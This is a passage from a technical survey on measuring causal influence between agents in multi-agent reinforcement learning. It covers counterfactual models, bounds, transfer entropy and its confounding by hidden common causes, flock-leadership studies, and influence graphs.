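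Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, the noise must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and noise in that range would have produced outcome 3 under the alternative action. If they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3, the same noise would have produced outcome 4. Each order gives its answer with certainty, and both fit the same data. Penalty sizes have a natural order, but directions of movement and combinations of symptoms don't, so somebody has to choose an order for them.

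The sepsis calculations also assume that all the noise terms are independent. This assumption fails if two agents draw on the same random numbers, or if something outside the model affects both, which is a more serious problem with logged data. One sign of failure is that the agents' actions still correlate after the observer has accounted for everything either agent could see or remember.

### Stability and bounds

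Oberst and Sontag thought the answer from the first order was unreasonable. The alternative action made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before, yet outcome 3 replaced outcome 2. They proposed a condition called *counterfactual stability* to rule this out. If outcome $i$ occurred, it can give way to outcome $j$ only if the change multiplies $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s:

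$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ is the probability after the real action and $p'$ the probability after the alternative. The factor is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. So outcome 2 could have stayed or given way to outcome 4, but not to outcome 3. Stability also excludes the second coin, because A's action doesn't change the probability of either direction.

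Stability alone doesn't give a unique answer, since outcome 2 could have stayed or changed. Oberst and Sontag get one by choosing a model that satisfies stability, the *Gumbel-max* model. The model adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the largest total. To answer a counterfactual question, one infers those random numbers from what happened and keeps them fixed while changing the probabilities.

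The Gumbel-max model can also give counterintuitive results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example in which a state could have come next in the real run but didn't. In a different situation, that state would ordinarily follow 60% of the time. The Gumbel-max model raises this probability to 65%, although one might expect that a state's failure to occur when it could have would not make it more likely. The paper adds a condition that excludes such increases, which returns the probability to 60% in this example.

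Their main proposal is to report the range of answers that the compatible models allow. When an order is waiting, Ben starts the sauce on 90% of evenings if Ana puts pasta on and 60% if she doesn't. He would start either way on at least 50% of these evenings, because 90% and 60% add up to 50 points more than 100%, and on at most 60%. He did start on Tuesday, so we divide these bounds by 90%, which gives a chance of between 56% and 67% that he would have started anyway. The chance that Ana's action made the difference is therefore between 33% and 44%. For the coin, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.

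The ranges are narrow when behaviour is predictable and wide when it is mostly chance. Lally and colleagues measured the average width of the ranges for the probabilities of next states in several simulated environments:

| Environment | No extra assumptions | With stability and their added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, more predictable moves | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Grid, less predictable moves | 0.65 | 0.55 |
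| Sepsis simulator | 0.14 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the two conditions don't exclude too many models. The figures also show that plausible conditions may do little to determine the answer, and that most of the precision in a single estimate comes from choosing one model.

They also used the ranges to recommend improvements to recorded runs, choosing the actions that would do best under the least favourable compatible model. In the sepsis simulator, the worst-case value of these recommendations averaged 1,660, against −85 for recommendations from the Gumbel-max model. Their method was bound to score higher, because it maximizes what the test measures. But the size of the gap shows how badly recommendations from a single causal model could turn out if a different model were true.

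Bounds would be harder to keep narrow for teams. Lally and colleagues consider one decision-maker whose environment has known probabilities, and they warn that loose bounds can quickly compound over several steps. In a team, the other agents' random choices would add uncertainty. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) deals with environments whose probabilities are known only within ranges. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2025) suggest using bounds in their decomposition, though this would be less efficient, but they report single estimates.

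### When the chosen order is wrong

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much a wrong assumption matters in a game where they knew the right answer. Six agents start at one point and move through three columns of points to a final column of three, choosing at each step to go up, down or straight. They succeed if two agents finish at each of the three final points. Each agent moves at random between 5% of the time, for the first agent, and 30%, for the sixth, and otherwise follows a shared rule that depends on where everyone is. The researchers built the game to satisfy noise monotonicity with the order "up, down, straight".

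From 500 failed runs, Triantafyllou and colleagues selected 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 75 percentage points. They calculated agent-specific effects for every combination of the other agents, then recalculated them with deliberate mistakes.

First, the researchers gave the calculation slightly wrong policies. They judged the estimates still good enough when the assumed chance of a random move was off by no more than 5 percentage points, especially where the true effect was small. For the first agent, a 5-point error could double the assumed chance or reduce it to zero.

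Triantafyllou and colleagues then used the right policies with the wrong order. Some wrong orders caused large errors, but the reverse of the right order caused relatively small ones. This follows from the definition, because reversing the order and replacing $U$ with $1-U$ leaves the model unchanged. The remaining error presumably came from estimating each effect with only 100 draws. Three moves have six possible orders, but each order is equivalent to its reverse, so there are only three different assumptions to choose from.

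Nobody knows the right order for the sepsis simulator, so the 2024 paper repeated that analysis with five other random orders. The average effects through the clinician and the AI changed with trust in much the same way each time. The 2025 paper did the same for its decomposition with five other orders, and the average percentages were similar.

These checks support the general pattern more than they support any single figure. They average over thousands of alternative actions, so errors in individual cases could cancel out, but someone investigating one death needs the figure for that patient. All the orders also satisfy noise monotonicity, so the tests don't show what would happen if chance entered in another way, as it does with the second coin or in the Gumbel-max model.

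In a separate test, Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis calculations with ten random seeds and found that the estimates barely varied. This shows that they had drawn enough samples, but not that the assumed order was correct, because a wrong order would give nearly the same wrong answer with every seed.

For a particular case, an observer can recalculate the effect under several orders and under the Gumbel-max model. If the results differ widely, the data aren't enough to determine the effect, and the observer should report the range.

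### Who moved first, and what they remembered

An action can influence only what comes after it. When Jaques and colleagues let some agents choose first, only those agents could influence the others. Without this order, agent A's action could depend on agent B's while B's depended on A's in the same step, and the calculation would be circular.

If agents choose at the same moment, A's action may still help predict B's in a model fitted to their recorded actions, because both agents reacted to the same thing. An observer can test for this by applying the influence measure to B's action at the same moment or one step earlier. The true effect there is zero, so any nonzero score is an error, and the scores for later steps probably contain a similar error.

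When agents move simultaneously, one can measure A's influence on B by looking at B's next action. This introduces another confounder, because the situation A saw affected A's action and may also have affected what B did next. In their third experiment, Jaques and colleagues therefore held fixed what A saw and remembered, along with B's action at the same step.

B's memory can also produce false influence. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a building points left or right with equal probability, and both agents follow it when they reach the next junction ten steps later, with the sign out of sight. If the observer takes into account only what B can see at the junction, A's turn predicts B's perfectly, even though B would have turned the same way whatever A did. The influence score would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, the highest possible average for a choice between two actions.

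If the observer also holds B's memory fixed, as Jaques and colleagues did, the score falls to zero. An observer who restarts a simulation from a saved moment has to restore the agents' memories too, because an agent with a blank memory may respond differently. In the model used for agent-specific effects, each agent acts only on the current state, so that state has to include anything the agent remembers. This assumption is harder to meet in teams that include people, because a person's memory can't be saved or restored.

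### Errors in a learned model

An observer who can't run a teammate's policy may train a network to predict the teammate's actions, but the network can predict well and still miss the influence completely. In the earlier example, A goes left 99% of the time and B copies A nine times in ten. A network that ignores A and always predicts "left" for B is right 89.2% of the time, while one that has learned the copying rule is right 90% of the time. Despite its similar accuracy, the first network gives an estimate of zero for A's influence.

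The error barely lowers the overall accuracy because A goes right on only about ten steps in every thousand. On those steps, the network that always predicts "left" would be wrong nine times in ten. The observer should check the predictions separately for each of A's actions, or make A go right more often and see whether the predictions hold.

Predicting B's next action is even harder if A can affect B only through the environment. Jaques and colleagues note that the network then has to learn both how the environment changes and what is happening inside B. The network's errors can bias the influence score upward because the score is a divergence, which can't be negative. Random errors in B's predicted probabilities therefore produce a positive score even when A has no influence. An observer can estimate the size of this false influence by including an agent that can't influence B, such as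 one in a separate copy of the game.

Errors in a model of the environment can grow with every simulated step, as they did in MAGIC's longer simulations. The sepsis calculations avoided this by using the simulator's true probabilities. A hospital would have to estimate those probabilities from patient data, and errors in those estimates would add to any caused by a wrong order.

### Actions the team never met in training

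A trained network produces action probabilities for any input, including situations that never came up in training. Suppose A always went left during training. Training adjusted B's network to respond well to "left" but did not directly shape its response to "right". That response may depend on the network's random initial values, or on what B learned from similar situations. Two teams could therefore behave identically in every ordinary run but have very different influence scores.

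If the observer runs B's real policy, the result is still a correct prediction of what this B would do. It would help show what happens if A breaks down and turns right, but it doesn't show that the agents learned to coordinate in this way. If the observer uses a learned model of B, even the prediction may be wrong, because the model's training data contains no examples of B responding to that action.

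Training several teams from different starting values helps tell these cases apart. If the teams all act alike in ordinary runs but respond differently to the unfamiliar action, the responses are probably arbitrary. It also helps to report how often each alternative action occurred in training.

The choice of baseline affects how much unfamiliar actions matter. They have little weight in the average that Jaques and colleagues use, and much more in MAGIC, which weights all alternatives equally. Shapley values have the same problem with unfamiliar groups.

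The experiments on agent-specific effects were less exposed to the problem. The sepsis policies come from a method that calculates an action for every possible state of the patient, including rare ones. In the grid with the planner, Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the actors to follow each instruction while carrying randomly chosen objects, so when they forced the second actor to pick up green, it had already practised that situation.

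### Teammates that would adapt

Measures that let teammates respond to a changed action assume that the teammates keep their current policies. For a change to one action in one run, this is usually right, because most trained agents don't learn during testing. If an agent adapts during a run by remembering earlier events, that adaptation is already part of its policy, as long as the observer tracks the agent's memory.

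The assumption that the other agents don't adapt is much less plausible for lasting changes. Suppose that B delivers all the crates in a warehouse and C has never learned to. Removing B reduces the team's result from 1 to 0, which is the drop to expect if B suddenly broke down. If the team then trains without B, C may learn the job and bring the result back to 1, in which case the team doesn't need B in the long run. To find out how much adaptation matters, one can measure the result again after the remaining agents have trained further.

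People adapt without anyone retraining them. The simulated clinician's trust in the AI stays fixed during a run, but a real clinician might override fewer recommendations after seeing several good ones, and more after seeing a bad one. An estimate of what would have happened if the AI had recommended something else at step 3 would then have to include the change in trust over the following steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues keep every policy fixed in their experiments and mention human policies that change over time as a direction for future research.

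### Which method needs which assumption

Every method in the table except the one-step difference reward also assumes that teammates keep their present policies. The difference reward doesn't need this assumption because it holds their actions fixed.

| Method | A model of how chance enters | Known order of moves | Teammates' memories | An accurate learned model | Alternatives familiar from training |
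|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence, using teammates' real policies | No | Yes, influencer first | Yes | No | Partly, as rare actions get little weight |
| Social influence, using predicted responses | No | Yes, effect on the next action | Yes, at least implicitly | Yes | Yes |
| MAGIC's simulated futures | Yes, if the environment is random | No | Yes, if agents have them | Yes | Yes |
| One-step difference reward in a copied simulator | No, for averages | No | No | No | No |
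| COMA's advantage | No | No | Yes, if they affect later actions | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values from runs with agents removed | No | No | No, each run starts afresh | No | Yes, including unfamiliar groups |
| Agent-specific effects and their decomposition | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the state | Yes, unless the true probabilities are known | Yes |

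## Can influence be found from recordings alone?

The methods described so far need the agents' policies, a simulator or a model of what would happen under other actions. An observer may have none of these, only a log of what each agent did and when. For example, Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2010), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe devices such as cameras that share an environment but belong to different owners, which limits how far anyone can inspect or control the others. The observer can use a log to test whether one agent's actions help to predict another's, but to treat that as influence, they have to assume that nothing missing from the log affected both agents.

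### Prediction as a measure of influence

One agent *Granger-causes* another if its past actions improve predictions of the other's next action beyond what the other's own past allows. The usual test fits two linear regressions. One predicts agent 2's action from agent 2's past, and the other adds agent 1's past. The score is

$$\ln \frac{\text{variance of the errors without agent 1's past}}{\text{variance of the errors with agent 1's past}},$$

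which is zero if agent 1's past doesn't help.

*Transfer entropy* applies the same idea without assuming that the relationship is linear. Writing $a_{1,<t}$ for everything agent 1 did before step $t$, it is

$$T_{1 \to 2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a_{2,t} \mid a_{2,<t},\, a_{1,<t})}{p(a_{2,t} \mid a_{2,<t})}\right].$$

This is the mutual information between agent 1's past and agent 2's present action, given agent 2's past. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) cites a proof by Barnett, Barrett and Seth that the two measures are equivalent when the variables are normally distributed.

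Transfer entropy needs a lot of data. If each agent has five actions and the observer looks three steps back, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible histories for a pair. Most will appear rarely or never, and chance patterns in the rare ones push the estimate up. To measure this bias, the observer can pair agent 1's log from one run with agent 2's log from another, which serves the same purpose as the earlier check with an agent in a separate copy of the game.

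### The hidden beacon

Suppose a beacon that the observer can't see flips a fair coin at every step and shows left or right. Agent 1 does what the beacon showed one step ago, and agent 2 does what the beacon showed two steps ago. Neither agent reacts to the other.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon (not logged) | L | R | R | L | R | L |
| Agent 1 | | L | R | R | L | R |
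| Agent 2 | | | L | R | R | L |

In the log, agent 2 always does what agent 1 did one step earlier, but agent 1 has zero causal effect on agent 2. If someone forced agent 1 to take the other action, agent 2 would carry on as before. Agent 2's own past is a series of coin flips and doesn't help to predict its next action, while agent 1's past predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit from agent 1 to agent 2, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and zero in the other direction, which makes agent 1 look like a leader and agent 2 like its follower.

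*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) criticizes transfer entropy on other grounds but says that a nonzero value "certainly implies a kind of influence". The beacon is a counterexample. Pairing logs from different runs wouldn't reveal the error, because each run has its own coin flips. The mismatched pairs would score close to zero, so the full bit would look like a real effect.

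If agent 2 ignored the beacon and actually copied agent 1, the log would be exactly the same, so more recordings can't distinguish the two cases. *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (2015) lists several alternatives to transfer entropy, such as time-delayed mutual information and momentary information transfer, but any measure calculated only from this log must give the same answer in both cases.

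Logging the beacon as well is not enough to show whether agent 2 follows the beacon or copies agent 1. With the beacon logged, the observer can calculate the *conditional transfer entropy* from agent 1 to agent 2, which takes the past of a third series, here the beacon, into account. This is correctly zero when both agents follow the beacon, but it would also be zero if agent 2 copied agent 1, because agent 1's action always matches what the beacon showed and so adds no information once the beacon is known. The observer can distinguish the two cases only if agent 1 sometimes departs from the beacon. For example, if agent 1 misread the beacon one time in ten, the observer could check whether agent 2 repeated the mistakes.

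### Influence that leaves no trace

As in the copying example, a leader who always goes left scores zero even if the others always follow. A log has no record of how they would have responded if the leader had gone right.

Even a leader whose actions vary can score zero. If agent 1 alternates between left and right and agent 2 copies it one step later, agent 2 also alternates. Agent 2's own past then predicts its next action perfectly, so agent 1's past does not improve the prediction.

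Influence can also stay hidden when it depends on what a third party does. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of two robots working a two-man saw, which moves only if one pushes while the other pulls. If both choose at random, the saw moves half the time whether the second robot pushes or pulls, so that robot's choice alone doesn't predict whether the saw moves. Once the observer knows the first robot's choice, the second robot's choice determines the result. James and colleagues construct an example with the same structure, in which the transfer entropy from each of two series to a third is zero but the conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit.

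Taking more agents into account can also hide influence. If two leaders always give the same signal, neither signal adds information once the observer knows the other, so both leaders have a conditional transfer entropy of zero even if everyone follows them. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a third variable removes the information it shares with the first and adds any information that appears only when the two are combined.

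The table compares three measures on these examples. *Lagged correlation* is the ordinary correlation between one agent's action and another's some steps later.

| Case | Is there an effect? | Lagged correlation | Transfer entropy | Conditional on the other logged agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents copy a hidden beacon | No | Perfect, agent 1 ahead | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Follower obeys a leader who always goes left | Yes | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
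| Follower copies a leader who alternates | Yes | Perfect, but in both directions | 0 | 0 |
| Two robots choose at random at the saw | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two leaders always give the same random signal | Yes, from at least one | Perfect for both | 1 bit each | 0 |

Rudolph and colleagues instead look for influence in how an agent's own logged reward varies with the other agents' settings. This suits devices that have their own goals. They point out that in a team with one shared reward, the method can only show which agents affect the overall result.

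### Who leads a flock

Biologists who study animal groups have long had to work from recordings. Nagy, Akos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with tracking devices and recorded them flying in flocks of up to ten. For each pair of birds, they looked for the delay at which one bird's direction best matched the other's:

$$\tau_{ij}^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \big\langle \cos\big(\psi_i(t) - \psi_j(t + \tau)\big) \big\rangle,$$

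where $\psi_i(t)$ is bird $i$'s direction of flight at time $t$ and the angle brackets denote an average over time. If the best delay is positive, bird $j$ turns after bird $i$, and bird $i$ counts as the leader. About 63% of the pairs had a clear leader, and the flocks appeared to have a hierarchy.

Researchers still use the measure. *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) finds average delays of up to about a quarter of a second and notes that this is close to pigeons' reaction times in other studies. Such delays would be expected if the birds were responding to each other. *Beyond boundaries*, which describes tools for analysing how groups move, reports a version of the method applied to footballers.

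Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014), in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking*, tested the measure on simulated animals that ignored each other. Each animal kept a fixed position relative to a preset path, apart from some random movement. Neither appeared to lead when they moved side by side, but when one was in front, it appeared to turn first. As the path bent, the front animal moved into the turn immediately while the one behind briefly swung outwards. In one set of simulations, the measure identified the front animal as the leader in all but one run.

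The path is a hidden common cause, like the beacon, and real groups have many possible ones, such as a familiar landmark for pigeons or the ball for footballers. Perna and colleagues don't rule out that the pigeons had leaders. They write that if the birds create their route by interacting, it is reasonable to credit the one in front with the decisions. But the delays can't show whether the birds create their route this way.

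Pettit, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons*, found that birds that flew faster alone tended to lead when flying with others, and that birds in front were more likely to appear as leaders. In their simulation, where the birds responded to each other, a difference in speed was enough to make one lead. So a faster bird may actually lead without knowing the way better. If the same agent is ahead in every log, an observer should check whether it is simply faster or sees things sooner.

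Averages over a whole flight can also hide influence in the other direction. A later analysis of pigeon data, *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011), found mutual links between birds alongside links from leaders to followers. *Coordinated Behaviour in Pigeon Flocks* calculates the delays over 20-second periods instead, so the leader it identifies in a pair can change during a flight.

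### Agents that are alike

Hidden common causes can be lasting traits as well as events like a flash from a beacon. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. But they might have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same taste for thrills that makes them both jump. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would stop Ian only if Joey's example influenced him.

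*Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if the relevant trait isn't recorded, the effects of homophily can't be separated from influence without further assumptions. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour gives information about Joey's trait, and therefore about Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. So Joey's past predicts Ian's future even if neither friend influences the other. Taking Ian's own past into account doesn't solve the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear.

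The same can happen in a team of learning agents. Two agents that have learned similar habits may end up working in the same area, and an observer looking for influence between neighbours will find that they behave alike even if neither influences the other. The two agents also see the same things, which can also make them behave alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate source of confounding and calls both sources nearly ubiquitous in social networks.

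A one-sided result does not rule out a shared cause. Christakis and Fowler, who studied whether obesity spreads between friends, compared pairs in which only one person had named the other as a friend. If the person named predicts the other's behaviour better than the reverse, a shared cause seems unlikely. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can arise when the people named differ systematically in the hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait affects behaviour differently at different levels. The beacon also produces a one-sided result, because one agent reacts sooner.

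Recording more about each agent helps if it captures the right traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. The study matched people on 46 characteristics, but the effect of any other trait that influenced both friendship and adoption could still be mistaken for influence between users.

They also mention estimating the size of the error by finding someone who is just as similar to Ian but can't have influenced him. In a team, this could be an agent that sees what agent 1 sees but is out of agent 2's sight. If its actions predict agent 2's actions as well as agent 1's do, the log is no evidence that agent 1 influences agent 2. In the beacon example, if an agent behind a wall copied the beacon after one step, it would also score 1 bit.

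### Predators that share a prey

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) faced the same difficulty with learned agents in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and used *convergent cross mapping*, a method from ecology. If agent 1 drives agent 2, agent 2's movements should contain information about what agent 1 did. The method therefore tries to reconstruct agent 1's positions from agent 2's recent history. If agent 1 does drive agent 2, the reconstruction should improve as the method uses more of the log, which is the "convergence" in the name.

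Their game had three predators chasing a faster prey. In one version, the predators ran straight at it. In another, they did the same, but imaginary springs connected them, so each one's movement affected the others. In a third, they had learned to hunt through a training method called MADDPG. The learned predators did best, with an average score of 13.7 on the paper's logarithmic scale, against 4.3 for the predators on springs and 1.9 for those that ran straight at the prey.

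All the predators follow the prey, so their movements are related even if they ignore each other. Barton and colleagues therefore intervened during testing instead of relying on ordinary recordings. They made one predator move like a double pendulum, with no regard for the prey, and measured whether its movements affected the others. They found a strong effect among the predators on springs, none among those that ran straight at the prey, and very little among those that had learned their behavior. They conclude that a team can perform well without coordinating.

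The test is convincing for the two simple designs, where the answer was known in advance. The result for the learned predators has another possible explanation. None of them had trained with a partner that swung like a pendulum, and they may have learned to coordinate only with one that hunts. Because the pendulum wasn't hunting, the test could also miss coordination that works through the prey, for example if one predator drives it towards another. *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) nevertheless proposes convergent cross mapping as a training signal for coordination. Agents could earn such a reward just by chasing the same prey.

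### Learning a causal graph from logs

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer from data which variables affect which. The PC algorithm, for example, starts with a link between every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent when certain other variables are held fixed. It assumes that the data include every common cause. Given the beacon log, it would keep the link between the two agents, and the order of events would make that link an arrow from agent 1 to agent 2.

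Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, builds explanations of a team on this kind of graph. The method learns a graph from the log and fits an equation for each variable. It then simulates what would happen if one agent acted at random while the others responded, and the fall in the team's result is that agent's contribution. It can also calculate Shapley values and turn the numbers into sentences. The agents in the experiments followed fixed rules, choosing the best-looking move with 70–80% consistency. There were 90 runs across four games:

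| Game | Agents and runs | Average result | Contributions | Synergy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with a bonus if both agents reach their goals together | 2 agents, 25 runs | 7.7 | 4.9, 5.3 | −0.10 |
| Spreading out to cover landmarks | 3 agents, 20 runs | −73.4 | −6.6, −9.4, −10.5 | 0.46 |
| Predators chasing prey | 2 agents, 20 runs | 0.0 | −8.3, 3.3 | −1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 3 agents, 25 runs | −4.5 | −1.1, −0.5, −0.7 | 0.34 |

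A negative contribution means the team would have done better if that agent had acted at random. Weinberg's discussion contradicts some of these figures. It describes all the contributions in the traffic game as positive, and elsewhere the paper treats the landmark agents as having improved the result.

The *synergy index* is supposed to show whether the team achieves more than its members do separately:

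$$\frac{Y - S}{\max(Y, S)},$$

where $Y$ is the team's result and $S$ is the sum of the results with only one agent active at a time. Weinberg reads the −1 in the predator game as severe interference between the predators. But the team's result there was zero, and the formula then gives −1 for any positive $S$, however small. When results are negative, the index has the wrong sign. With a result of −73.4, an index of 0.46 requires $S$ to be about −50, so by this formula the landmark team did *worse* than the sum of its members. Weinberg reports it as doing 46% better. The positive index for the traffic lights has the same problem.

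The evidence that the contributions are causal is thin. In the grid, the agent with the higher skill setting had the higher contribution, which is encouraging but is only one comparison between two agents. Weinberg also reports that the contributions varied little between random seeds and that the fitted equations explained 62–78% of the variation in the data, but neither result tests the causal arrows. In the beacon example, an equation that predicted agent 2's actions from agent 1's would explain 100% of the variation and give the same answer every time, but every simulated intervention on agent 1 would give the wrong result.

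The paper doesn't show any of the learned graphs or compare one with a graph known to be correct, and its list of limitations omits hidden common causes. A direct test would be to hide a beacon in one of the games, or to replace an agent in the real game and check whether the team's result changed as the learned model predicted. Until someone runs such a test, the contributions are best read as predictions from a fitted model.

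### A few random actions

An observer who can't rerun the team may still be able to have one agent act at random now and then. Ten random actions can show whether agent 2 is copying agent 1 or both are following the beacon, which even a million ordinary steps can't. Suppose agent 1 chooses its action by flipping its own coin on one step in twenty, and the log marks those steps. If agent 2 is copying agent 1, it will repeat every random action. If both normally follow the beacon, agent 2 will match each random action only half the time, so the chance of its matching ten in a row is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

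Weaker effects take more trials to measure. Ana's action raised the chance that Ben started the sauce from 35% to 65%. To estimate that 30-point difference to within about 10 points, the restaurant's owner would need around 350 evenings on which a coin flip decided what Ana did. The owner should also record what else was happening, because opposite effects in different situations can average out to zero. With the two-man saw, one robot's random choices would seem to make no difference unless the log also included what the other robot was doing.

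Occasional random actions disturb a team less than replacing an agent with a pendulum, and the agent's teammates mostly stay in familiar situations. A random action at the wrong moment could still cause a collision. The observer can limit them to safe steps and to actions the agent might reasonably have taken, but the results then apply only to such steps and actions.

Some logs contain the necessary randomness, because many learned policies give each action a probability and then draw one at random. If the log records the probability of the action taken, the observer can weight each step by one divided by that probability. Ana puts pasta on 90% of the time when there is an order, so each evening when she does so gets a weight of $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$. Without an order, she puts pasta on only 10% of the time, so each evening when she does so gets a weight of 10. The two kinds of evening then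 count equally, and Ben's weighted chance of starting the sauce when Ana puts pasta on is $(90\% + 40\%)/2 = 65\%$. The same calculation for evenings when she doesn't gives 35%.

This is the answer the coin would have produced, and the owner can get it without seeing the orders, as long as the chance behind Ana's choices doesn't also affect Ben. The method fails if the policy involves no chance. Agent 1, for example, always does what the beacon showed, so every probability in its log would be 1 and the weights would change nothing.

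## How is an influence graph drawn, and what do its arrows leave out?

A team of ten agents has 90 ordered pairs, so a run of 500 steps gives 45,000 scores for how much one agent influenced another. To make these scores readable, an observer can condense them into an *influence graph*, a diagram with a dot for each agent and weighted arrows for the influence between them. Some papers use the term differently. In *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the influence graph is part of the model from the start and specifies which agents can affect each other, whereas the graphs in this section are measurements and can be wrong.

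### From scores to arrows

Drawing the graph takes up to four steps:

1. Calculate a score for each ordered pair of agents at each step.
2. Average each pair's scores over the run, or over many runs.
3. Divide the averages by a total, to turn them into shares.
4. Delete the arrows that fall below some threshold.

Averaging the scores over time hides when the influence occurred. A score of 4 at one step in a hundred and 0 at the rest produces the same arrow as a score of 0.04 at every step. Influence between trained agents is often concentrated in a few moments, as with the messages that Jaques and colleagues studied. If the scores can be negative, as difference rewards can, an agent that helps a teammate half the time and hinders it equally the other half gets no arrow to that teammate.

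The third step changes what the arrows mean. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways of doing it. Dividing by all the influence that an agent exerts shows which teammates its actions affect most. Dividing by all the influence that an agent receives shows whose actions matter most to it, which helps in deciding whom it should coordinate with. Suppose three robots have these average scores:

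| Arrow | Average score | Share of what the sender exerts | Share of what the receiver receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.40 | 80% | 83% |
| A to C | 0.10 | 20% | 67% |
| B to A | 0.05 | 50% | 71% |
| B to C | 0.05 | 50% | 33% |
| C to A | 0.02 | 20% | 29% |
| C to B | 0.08 | 80% | 17% |

If an observer draws arrows only for average scores of at least 0.10, the graph has two arrows, both from A. If the observer instead uses senders' shares of at least 30%, it has four, including C to B but not A to C, although A's effect on C is larger than C's effect on B. With receivers' shares of at least 30%, the graph includes A to C but not C to B. All three graphs come from the same data, so a reader needs to know which division the observer used, and preferably to see the original scores as well.

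Pieroth and colleagues also include each agent's influence on itself, which the table leaves out. If B's rewards depend mostly on its own actions, its influence on itself makes up most of B's total, and the arrows from its teammates become thin.

### The best and worst an agent could do

Pieroth and colleagues propose a score designed for this kind of graph. At each step, they hold the other agents' actions fixed and ask how good or bad agent $i$'s choice could make things for agent $j$:

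$$U^{i \to j}(s, a) = \max_{a_i'} Q_j\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big) - \min_{a_i'} Q_j\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

Here $Q_j$ is the amount by which agent $j$'s rewards from then on can be expected to exceed its long-run average, given the state and everyone's current actions. As in COMA, it includes everyone's later responses. The *total impact measurement* averages the gap over a long run:

$$TI^{i \to j} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, U^{i \to j}(s, a),$$

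where $d(s)$ is the share of time that the team spends in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$ there. The *state impact measurement* averages over actions in one state only, which can reveal an agent that matters a great deal in a few situations and hardly at all in the rest.

The measure needs a separate reward for each agent. If the team shares one reward, $Q_j$ is the same for every $j$, so all the arrows leaving an agent have the same weight and the graph reduces to one number per agent.

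In practice, someone has to estimate $Q_j$ from experience. Pieroth and colleagues prove that the error in an arrow is at most twice the largest error in the estimated values:

$$\left| TI^{i \to j} - \widehat{TI}^{i \to j} \right| \le 2 \max_{s,a} \left| Q_j(s,a) - \hat Q_j(s,a) \right|.$$

The bound has a factor of two because the value estimate can be too high for the best action and too low for the worst. If a delivered crate is worth 1 and the value estimates are off by up to 0.2, an arrow can be off by 0.4. The bound uses the largest error in any situation, including those the team rarely meets, and an observer usually doesn't know that error.

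Pieroth and colleagues also prove that their running estimate of an arrow's weight converges under some assumptions. Every agent must be able to see the state and all the actions, and every policy must give every action some probability. The team must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a robot that breaks down permanently. The value estimates must also converge. If they converge to wrong values, the arrows' weights converge to wrong values too, with an error within the bound above.

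### Two tests with known structure

The first test used small random environments with five agents, five states and two actions per agent. Pieroth and colleagues could switch off the influence between chosen pairs and calculate the correct graph exactly. Over 50 random seeds, the estimates improved steadily in every version, but the final error was largest where the fewest agents influenced each other. The score, like a divergence, can't be negative, so errors in the estimated values add false arrows between independent agents.

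This false influence grows with the number of actions, because the average gap between the best and worst noisy estimates widens as there are more of them. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average gap is about 1.1 times their standard deviation with two actions and 2.3 times with five. An agent with more options can therefore look more influential even if it has no effect.

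The second test was a game in which three agents collect coins on a 10-by-10 grid. Each coin belongs to one agent but is worth 1 to whichever agent picks it up. If agent 1 takes a coin belonging to agent 2 or 3, the owner loses 2. Agent 3 also loses 2 when agent 2 takes one of its coins. No other pickup causes a penalty. The agents learned to grab every coin they could.

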